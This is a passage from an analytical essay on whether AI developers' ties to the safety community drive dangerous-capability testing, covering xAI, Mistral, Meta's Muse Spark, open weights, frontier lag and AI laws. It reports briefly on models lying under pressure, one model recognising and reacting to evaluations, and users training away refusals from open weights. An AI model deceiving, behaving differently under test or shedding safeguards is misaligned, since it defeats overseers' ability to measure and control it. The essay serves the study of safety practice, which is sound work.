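Musk has feared AI longer than almost any other founder. After his 2014 warning, he told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. That year he also backed SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026).

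Musk also has a great deal of power at xAI, so if founders' fears lead to thorough testing, xAI's testing should be among the best, but it is not. The ailabwatch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI had only a few safety staff in 2025. The company's main test for loss of control was a benchmark that measures whether a model lies when pressured to, and xAI would accept a model that lied up to half the time. A model can pass such a test while pursuing goals of its own, so passing is weak evidence about the danger that Musk describes.

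But xAI does test its models, and Musk's fear may help explain why. The Future of Life Institute sorts dangerous capability tests into five categories, and xAI reported something in four of them, as many as OpenAI. It reported nothing on whether its model could automate AI research. Musk's fear has not led the company to test well, however. Its tests relied heavily on standard question sets, and reviewers criticized its weak efforts to draw out the model's full abilities.

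One explanation is that a founder can believe AI is dangerous without believing that testing is the remedy. Musk has argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. He has defended xAI's lack of a separate safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job. A former employee quoted by The Decoder said that Musk sees safety measures as censorship. According to Bloomberg, Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

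Another possibility is that Musk mainly fears AI in other people's hands. He argued in court that safety required keeping AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been fine with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it.

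xAI is evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that a founder's fear of AI is enough to produce thorough testing. Z.ai is weaker evidence against it, since its chief executive signed the call to ban superintelligence, yet the institute found no details of any dangerous capability tests for its main model. But xAI's case doesn't show that belief has no effect, because the company might have tested even less under a founder who dismissed the risk. It also isn't clear evidence that ties matter, because xAI still had some ties to the safety community when it published its weak framework in 2025.

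### Mistral's sceptical leadership

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has long dismissed extreme risks. In a 2024 interview he said that the debate about existential risk was ill defined and had little scientific evidence behind it, and he said the same of the claim that language models could help make biological weapons. Someone who believes this has an obvious reason not to test models for that ability. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous capability tests in any area for Mistral Large 3, the company's main model.

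Mistral's leader, Mensch, doubts that AI poses extreme risks, and the company has no known ties to the safety community. It reports no tests, and there is no way to tell whether his doubts or the lack of ties explains this. Mistral may also run tests that it doesn't publish. Mensch says AI's biggest near-term risk is its influence on how people think and vote, but the institute found no sign that Mistral tests for manipulation either, so his doubts about extreme risks can't fully explain the missing tests.

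A more useful case would be a developer with strong ties whose leaders dismissed catastrophic risk. If it tested thoroughly, its leaders' fears could not explain the testing. None of the eight developers coded earlier clearly fits. Meta comes closest, but its one tie in 2026 is through Alexandr Wang, an executive who takes the danger seriously, so he brought both the tie and the belief.

### If the community shaped the founders' beliefs

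Defenders of the safety community can reasonably reply that founders who fear AI may have learned to do so from the community's books, papers and conversations. If so, the diagram needs a fourth box for the community's ideas, with an arrow into belief, and belief mediates the community's influence.

In the earlier example, suppose that only 20 of the 100 founders would have been worried without the community, instead of 50. Average testing would then have been 2.8 capabilities per developer instead of 4. The community would have raised the industry average by 1.2 capabilities, even though a developer's own ties had no effect on its testing.

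Whether to hold founders' beliefs constant depends on which effect researchers want to estimate. To estimate the effect of a developer's own ties, they should compare founders who held the same beliefs just before forming ties, wherever those beliefs came from. To estimate the community's total influence, they should not hold constant any beliefs the community helped create. They should also avoid beliefs recorded after the ties began, because an adviser may have changed the founder's mind.

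Knowing whether founders' beliefs came before their contact with the safety community could help settle whether those beliefs led to the ties. Musk voiced his fears about AI nine years before he launched xAI, and the Future of Life Institute quotes Altman writing in 2015, the year OpenAI began, that people should be afraid of advanced machine intelligence. These dates suggest that belief came before either company's ties, but they don't show when either man first came across the community's ideas.

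Belief is a confounder if a founder was already worried about AI before reading or meeting anyone from the community, and at least partly a mediator if the founder was unconcerned until a particular book or conversation. Dated emails, early drafts and interviews with people who knew the founders at the time would be better evidence of this timing than founders' later recollections, because founders have reasons to tell flattering stories about their motives. The 2026 trial was not a good place to settle the matter either, since the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers, ABC News reported.

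Timing alone would not show that exposure to arguments about extreme risk changed a founder's beliefs, because founders also choose what to read and whom to meet. Mensch knows these arguments well enough to dispute them, so exposure does not persuade everyone. If it persuades only those already inclined to worry, that inclination is a confounder too. The most convincing evidence would come from chance encounters. For example, a study could compare founders who heard a talk on AI risk at a conference they attended for other reasons with similar founders who happened to miss it.

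## Open weights as cause, proxy and result

Founders' beliefs also affect whether a company publishes its models' weights. When the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. Users of a closed model can only send it requests through the developer's app or programming interface.

Developers that publish the weights of their best models tend to have weak ties to the safety community. If publishing weights changes how much a company tests, it could create a gap in testing between strongly and weakly tied developers even if ties had no effect. Test results can also influence whether a company publishes the weights, which makes openness hard to adjust for.

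### Reasons to test more, and less

A developer can retrain or switch off a closed model that turns out to have a dangerous ability, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Users of an open model can also remove the filters that screen requests and answers, and can weaken the model's refusals with further training. The developer therefore has good reason to find out before release what the model can do without safeguards.

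Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta launched in April 2026, shows how much safeguards can depend on the developer hosting the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes safeguards that include refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users who might be dangerous. The deployed system refused 98% of one set of biological requests. Someone with the weights could escape the monitoring completely and try to train the refusals away.

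On the other hand, a company that gives its model away has no hosted service to protect from criminals, so it has one less commercial reason to test. Its leaders may also see openness as a form of safety. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that AI is too dangerous for wide distribution. A founder with this view will probably publish weights and have little interest in the safety community, so openness is partly a proxy for the founder's beliefs.

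An open-weight developer may also expect outsiders to do some of the testing. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* notes that publishing weights lets the wider community assess a model's capabilities independently. But most outsiders get the weights only after release, when it is too late to withhold them.

Counting only the tests that developers report on their own models understates how much testing open models receive, because outsiders test them too. For example, Meta's staff tested DeepSeek V3 and two other Chinese open models for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or secrets) to put Muse Spark's results in context.

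### Marginal risk

A common defence of open releases is that their marginal risk is low. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If a stronger model is already free to download, publishing a weaker one may add very little risk.

Meta reasoned this way about Muse Glimmer, a small model whose weights it published in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists Glimmer's scores on six tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Kimi K3, a larger open model, did better on all six, and Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta inferred that the risk was "moderate or lower" because Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark, which already had that rating.

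A developer behind the leaders can therefore justify skipping some tests, whatever its ties to the safety community, but only if someone has tested the stronger model properly.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Meta's framework covers only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. That baseline excludes other companies' AI models, but Meta included them in its comparison for Glimmer.

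The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards. Yet an open model that Meta did not name had similar scores on tests of the main obstacles facing an attacker:

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Unnamed open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

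Compared with a world without AI, Muse Spark looked dangerous. Compared with what people could already download, publishing its weights might have added little.

Marginal-risk reasoning also allows danger to build up gradually. If ten developers in turn publish a model that scores two points higher than the best open one, each can say that its own contribution was small, but together they raise the best open score by 20 points.

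### Ties and openness among eight developers

The table below sorts the eight developers coded earlier by their ties in 2026 and by whether their main model has open weights.

| | Main model closed | Main model open |
|---|---|---|
| Ties score of 1 or 2 | 4 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta) | 0 |
| Ties score of 0 | 2 (Amazon, xAI) | 2 (Mistral, DeepSeek) |

Meta counts as closed because of Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model as of September 2026. Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights when it released the model that month, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

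No developer with ties has an open main model, so the table allows a comparison of testing only among closed developers. Developers with ties average about 1.8 points higher than those without on the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades. Among closed developers the gap is about 1.4, so openness might account for roughly a quarter of the difference.

That estimate is fragile because Amazon has no grade, so xAI is the only graded developer with weak ties and closed models. If xAI had received an F instead of a D−, openness would seem to account for none of the gap. The comparison would have been impossible in 2023, when xAI still had ties and Meta's Llama models were open, which left Amazon as the only weakly tied developer with closed models.

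Some strongly tied developers publish the weights of secondary models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

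Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open models.

OpenAI ran these tests because anyone would be able to retrain the model. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark report because users would not have the weights. So openness can lead to more testing, at least at a company with safety researchers on its staff. Openness may have less effect elsewhere, but gpt-oss is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI also had plenty of money and tests it had already developed for its closed models.

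xAI and Amazon have the opposite combination, weak ties and closed main models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A refusal test like this is more useful for a closed model, whose developer controls the safeguards, than for an open one.

Amazon was coded as having no ties to the safety community, yet it has published a safety framework and worked with METR. Commercial motives or spillover could explain this.

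### What developers of open models report

Published results also suggest that open-weight developers report less. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety reporting for seven models, distinguishing tests run before safeguards were applied from tests run after. For open models, the tests run before safeguards matter more, because users can remove the safeguards.

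OpenAI reported results from both before and after safeguards for o1, while Anthropic reported only results from before safeguards for Claude 3.5 and Google reported only results from after them for Gemini 1.5. The open-weight developers reported less. Meta said it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, but gave little detail. Alibaba reported only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with safeguards in place, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

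These results can't separate openness from ties, since none of the three open models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They also date from July 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss with much more thorough tests. A count of how often open releases report dangerous capability tests would need many more models and should also record each developer's ties.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark

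Meta switched from open to closed weights, so researchers can compare its testing before and after the switch. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and published a 158-page safety report.

According to the report, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it put the model in the "high risk" category. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It gave cyberattacks and loss of control that rating even without safeguards.

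It is tempting to conclude that closing the weights led Meta to test more, or at least to report more. But a lot else changed in the same year:

- Meta got new AI leadership. After critics panned Llama 4, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI unit, as Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes.
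- It hired safety staff. Wang brought people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Labs, according to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.
- Its models improved. Muse Spark was competitive with the leading models on many benchmarks, so there was more danger to look for.
- California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026.
- Outside evaluators became involved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Muse Spark, and Meta took part in METR's risk report.

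Meta also revised its framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the new version covered loss of control and introduced detailed safety reports. The framework's standards apply to both open and closed models, so closing the weights can't fully explain the new reports.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Apollo's finding therefore led to some of the additional testing in 2026.

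Wang and the staff he brought with him probably also strengthened Meta's ties to the safety community. They could have argued for both closed weights and more testing.

### Whether test results kept Muse Spark closed

Wang has said that safety checks made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. If so, the decision not to release the weights openly was partly a result of testing. The "high risk" finding supports this. Meta's framework allows the release of a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk, and some of Muse Spark's safeguards work only on a hosted service.

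However, Meta had doubts about open releases long before it launched Muse Spark. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* took this as a sign that Meta might not publish its most advanced models. In April 2026 Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems, so that work had barely begun when Zuckerberg wrote, and tests of Muse Spark cannot have prompted his caution.

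Commercial motives may have contributed too. Kahn notes that Meta kept Muse Spark mostly inside its own products, with a preview for selected partners, making it even more restricted than rivals' paid models. Meta could have withheld the weights without restricting access this much.

Meta's plan to keep Muse Spark closed also limited the testing, because under the company's framework planned deployment helps determine which tests it runs. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning and postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons until a future release would make it necessary. The results may then have strengthened the case for keeping the model closed.

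### Meta's return to open weights

Meta soon began publishing weights again.

| Weights or model released in 2026 | Access | Meta's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Closed | High chemical and biological risk before safeguards |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Closed | High chemical, biological or cyber risk not ruled out before safeguards |
| Muse Glimmer, August | Open | Moderate or lower risk, partly inferred |
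| Muse Spark 1.2, October | Open | Met the thresholds for release |

The July assessment comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. In August Zuckerberg released Glimmer, published his essay and promised developers access to Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta published the weights of version 1.2 in October under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms.

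Releasing Muse Spark Open was a much bigger step than releasing Glimmer. It has 816 billion parameters, compared with about 30 billion for Glimmer, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training and that the model met the framework's thresholds.

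It is unclear why Meta became willing to release such a model. The additional training may have reduced the risk enough. Meta may also have become more willing to accept the risk, because other open models had improved or because Zuckerberg wanted to distribute AI widely. In the announcement, Meta doesn't say how well the safety training holds up when users retrain the model.

These releases are easier to compare with each other than with Llama 4, because Wang ran Meta's AI work throughout and California's law was already in force. Meta's framework calls for an updated safety report when a closed model becomes open. If the update for Muse Spark Open covers malicious fine-tuning, it would be good evidence that opening a model led Meta to run a test it had skipped for a closed one.

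### When to adjust for openness

If test results decide which models stay closed, comparing only developers with closed models can hide a real effect of ties.

Suppose 40 developers all plan to publish their weights. Twenty have strong ties and 20 have weak ties. Sixteen of those with strong ties test their models, compared with eight of those with weak ties, and in this example the strong ties caused the doubling. Half of the developers that test find something dangerous and keep their weights closed, while all the other developers publish.

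All 12 developers that end up closed have tested their models. Among the open ones, eight of 12 strongly tied developers have tested theirs, compared with four of 16 weakly tied ones. A researcher who looked only at closed developers would wrongly conclude that ties make no difference to whether developers test.

Researchers should therefore find out when and why each developer chose its release policy. If a founder chose it before forming ties or running tests, it makes sense to compare developers with the same policy. If safety staff persuaded the company to keep its weights closed, openness is a mediator, and researchers should not hold it constant. If the company decided after seeing test results, researchers should use its earlier release plans instead of its final policy.

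## Distance from the capability frontier

A developer behind the capability frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time, has less reason to test for dangerous capabilities, whatever its ties to the safety community. Developers that publish their best models' weights usually trail the leading closed developers by some months. The developers with the strongest ties have mostly been at the frontier, so distance from it could explain much of the difference in testing between developers with strong and weak ties.

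### Why trailing developers have less reason to test

A test is worth more to a developer when it is more likely to find a danger. For example, a cyberattack test might cost $1 million, and finding the danger before release might save the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If a leading developer puts the chance of finding danger at 20%, the test is worth $4 million to it. A developer a year behind might put the chance at 2%, which makes the test worth only $400,000. If both companies test only when the expected savings exceed the cost, only the leading developer will run the test.

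A founder who also counts harm to outsiders might value the same finding at $100 million. A test with a 2% chance of producing it would then be worth $2 million, so the trailing company would run it too. Beliefs and ties may therefore matter most some way behind the frontier, because a company near the frontier has reason to test even if it cares only about money.

Trailing developers can also rely on rivals' published results, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. If a stronger model can't write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a weaker one probably can't either. But a model that is behind overall can be ahead on a particular skill, so rivals' results are only a rough guide to what it can do. Amazon (2026) published benchmark scores for its model Ergo and its competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude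 Fable 5.2 on one coding test (77.9 to 75.2) but much lower on another (29.3 to 69.9).

Some trailing developers also have much smaller budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about 1% of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4, though it labels its figure for xAI speculative. The two models have similar capability scores.

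Regulators may also pay less attention to these developers. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed frontier models but apparently not open ones. However, governments do test the strongest open models, which gives those models' developers another reason to leave testing to others.

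### Thresholds and competitor clauses

Most safety frameworks tie a developer's duties to capability thresholds. A company whose models are far below the thresholds has little to do except check that they remain below them.

xAI's February 2025 draft framework shows how capability thresholds can favour weaker models. It covered only models not yet in development, and it gave example thresholds alongside rival models' scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the example threshold was 30% and the leading model at the time scored 35%. A model too weak to reach 30% would have passed without safeguards.

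Other frameworks directly compare a model's risks with those of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time, since each company can point to the risks others already accept.

Such clauses can help leaders as well as followers, because a leader can argue that a rival will soon catch up. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. These pledges concern how a company responds to test results, though, so weakening them does not necessarily reduce testing.

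### Whether the lead or the ties came first

Distance from the frontier is a confounder only if it affects both a developer's ties to the safety community and its testing. It probably does, because safety researchers with limited time have good reason to approach the company most likely to be the first to build a dangerous model. METR's risk report, for example, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company a year behind would attract less interest from safety researchers, even if its leaders welcomed it.

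But a developer's lead in capability does not explain every tie to the safety community. Anthropic's founders had close links to that community before the company released a model. Those links may have helped it take the lead by attracting researchers who would not have worked elsewhere. If so, capability is partly a mediator, and holding it constant hides some of the community's influence.

Meta seems to have gained a tie because it fell behind. After critics panned Llama 4, it hired Alexandr Wang, who accounts for its one point for ties in 2026. The idea that leading the field causes ties therefore fits partnerships with outside evaluators better than ties through founders or senior staff.

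### Comparing developers at equal capability

The main remedy is to compare developers when their models were equally capable, even if they reached that level on different dates. If two companies both start testing at the same capability level, but one reaches it in April and the other in December, a comparison in September will show only one of them testing. A comparison at equal capability will correctly show no difference.

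Measuring distance from the frontier requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI explains that only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

With such a scale, researchers can calculate how long each developer took to test for a given danger:

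*lag = date of the developer's first published test for the danger − date it first released a model at the chosen level*

A negative lag means the developer published a test before its models reached that level. The table below uses cyberattacks as the danger and an index score of 146 as the level, because several developers have released models that score just above it.

| Developer | First model at 146 or above | Release date | First published cyber test | Lag |
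|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (147.3) | 16 April 2025 | Before o3 | Below zero |
| xAI | Grok 4 (147.4) | 9 July 2025 | By the end of 2025 | At most 175 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | By 24 October 2026 | At most 270 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (146.6) | 11 February 2026 | None found by 3 June 2026 | At least 112 days |

OpenAI had already reported hacking tests for o1, an earlier model. The entry for xAI is generous because it counts the company's refusal test for Grok 4 Fast. Moonshot's date is the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, when the company described measuring the model's ability to write exploits. Moonshot or xAI may have published a test earlier, which would shorten that company's lag.

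Z.ai's entry is a minimum because the Future of Life Institute had found no dangerous capability tests for Z.ai's main model by 3 June, when it stopped collecting evidence. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out developers that have not yet published a test would make trailing developers as a group look quicker to publish than they are.

OpenAI was quicker to publish tests than the other three, so differences in capability can't fully explain the others' delay. But Moonshot and Z.ai reached the same level of capability more than nine months after OpenAI. Customers could already use equally capable models by then, so the two developers could argue that their own models added little risk. However, later developers can use public test sets that did not exist when the leaders started, so testing should cost them less.

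xAI has a weaker excuse. It reached 146 less than three months after OpenAI and 82 days before Anthropic, which got there with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Anthropic had already tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142, for biological risk. Trailing the frontier therefore can't explain why xAI tested less than Anthropic. Its ties may not explain it either, since xAI still had some in mid-2025.

### The size of the gap in late 2026

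*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, using another index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a higher-scoring open model appears.

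Amazon, which has weak ties to the safety community, was further behind. Its model Ergo had 323 points and trailed the frontier by 177 days. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so it no longer clearly counts as a closed developer.

Mistral's distance from the frontier is harder to estimate because Raschka gives no figure for it. In Amazon's comparison, Mistral Large 4 beat GPT-5.5 on eight of 12 tests, which suggests that it was no more than about seven months behind on most of them. In April, the US government's AI testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

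The gap in hacking ability is larger than Kimi's gap in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

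The best open-weight developers have caught up somewhat, but not steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, their average lag in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers as a group have trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Whether testing grew as the gap closed

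Moonshot is the clearest case of a developer that tested more as it caught up. In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined its previous model, Kimi K3, before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

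Three months later, Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. It measured and reduced this ability before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this work frank, and unusual for a model launch.

One would expect this if developers test more as they approach the frontier. But Moonshot may have acted because of the government tests, the growing public fear of AI-powered hacking that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes, or both. Moonshot appears to have few ties of its own to the safety community, so any influence from the community probably reached it as spillover.

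Meta also fits the pattern. Its first detailed safety report was for Muse Spark, whose score on the Epoch Capabilities Index matched the frontier of two months earlier. But Meta's leadership, staff and legal duties changed in the same year, so the smaller gap may not be why it published the report.

There is less evidence for the other developers. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral F grades based on evidence from before GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 came out, so the grades can't show whether these companies tested more as their models improved in the second half of 2026.

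### Limits of matching on capability

A general capability index is a poor measure of danger. In the government tests of Kimi K3, the model could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks that involved flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The most cyber-capable models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average, according to TechInformed. Yet Axios reports that Kimi K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular measure of general ability. Matching developers on general ability would pair Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, with companies whose models were much better at hacking.

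The Decoder offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which would contain few examples of hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards also made Moonshot's model less dangerous, which is an unusual form of spillover.

Matching on a cyber index would be better, but a released model's cyber score can be partly a result of testing. Moonshot, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability after measuring it. Researchers would need the score from before the reduction, which perhaps only the developer has.

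The lag calculation also relies on public dates. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. Unpublished tests have the opposite effect, because a developer that tested promptly but kept the results to itself looks slow or negligent.

The results also depend on the chosen level. Raising it from 146 to 148 would make GLM-5.1, from April 2026, Z.ai's first qualifying model and cut the company's minimum lag from 112 days to 57. It would also disqualify Grok 4. These models' scores are uncertain by more than two points in either direction, so a careful study would repeat the calculation at several levels.

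Matching on capability leaves very few developers to compare. Most of the weakly tied companies that had reached 146 by spring 2026 were Chinese developers that publish their weights, so they differed from Anthropic and OpenAI in jurisdiction and openness as well as ties. xAI was the main exception. Amazon and Mistral have since moved well past that level with Ergo and Mistral Large 4, so researchers now have two more weakly tied developers outside China to compare.

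## Jurisdiction and legal duties

Most of the weakly tied developers near the capability frontier are Chinese, and most of the strongly tied ones are American. Location can affect ties, because many safety organizations are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and a company in Hangzhou has fewer chances to hire from them. It can also affect testing, because some governments now require developers to assess dangerous capabilities. Jurisdiction is therefore a likely confounder, although any law the safety community helped shape would also be one of the ways the community influences testing.

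Legal duties can't explain much of the early adoption of safety frameworks. All twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list published one before the first American law requiring one took effect. Since that law took effect, developers have had a legal reason to publish that is unrelated to their ties to the safety community.

### Which rules cover whom

The table lists the main rules. The thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, a common measure of computing power.

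| Rule | Coverage | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, and others the EU designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments | January 2026 |
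| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Safety framework and yearly independent audit | January 2028, with some duties from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Assess and reduce risks, report to the government | January 2026 |
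| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | August 2023 |

The EU's rules cover more models than any other Western rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that three known models exceeded 10²⁶ calculations and about fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU requires developers of these models to address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

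The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties are binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

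California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and to follow what they wrote. It doesn't list any tests and leaves most of the content to the developer. The EU Code is more demanding. The passage METR quotes requires a signatory's risk tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of what the model can do. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A signatory's framework must show who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

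In California, a developer assessing marginal risk may disregard information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model of the same general kind. The developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same one.

The final RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in March 2026, puts the heaviest duties on large developers (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

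Congress could still replace state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override the state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

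South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life and report to the science ministry. When the law took effect, the government promised at least a year without fines. China's measures began much earlier but mostly concern different dangers. The required assessments focus on a service's output, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content. China's guidance on loss of control and weapons is voluntary. A Chinese developer can therefore do a lot of legally required testing that would not count as dangerous capability testing.

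### Where a company is based, where it sells and whom it fears

A study that records only where developers are headquartered will often get their legal duties wrong, because most of the relevant laws apply based on where a company does business. European rules also cover foreign companies that supply the European market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). SB 53 defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, without mentioning headquarters.

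The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, but the AI Act still applies to them if they offer a covered model in Europe.

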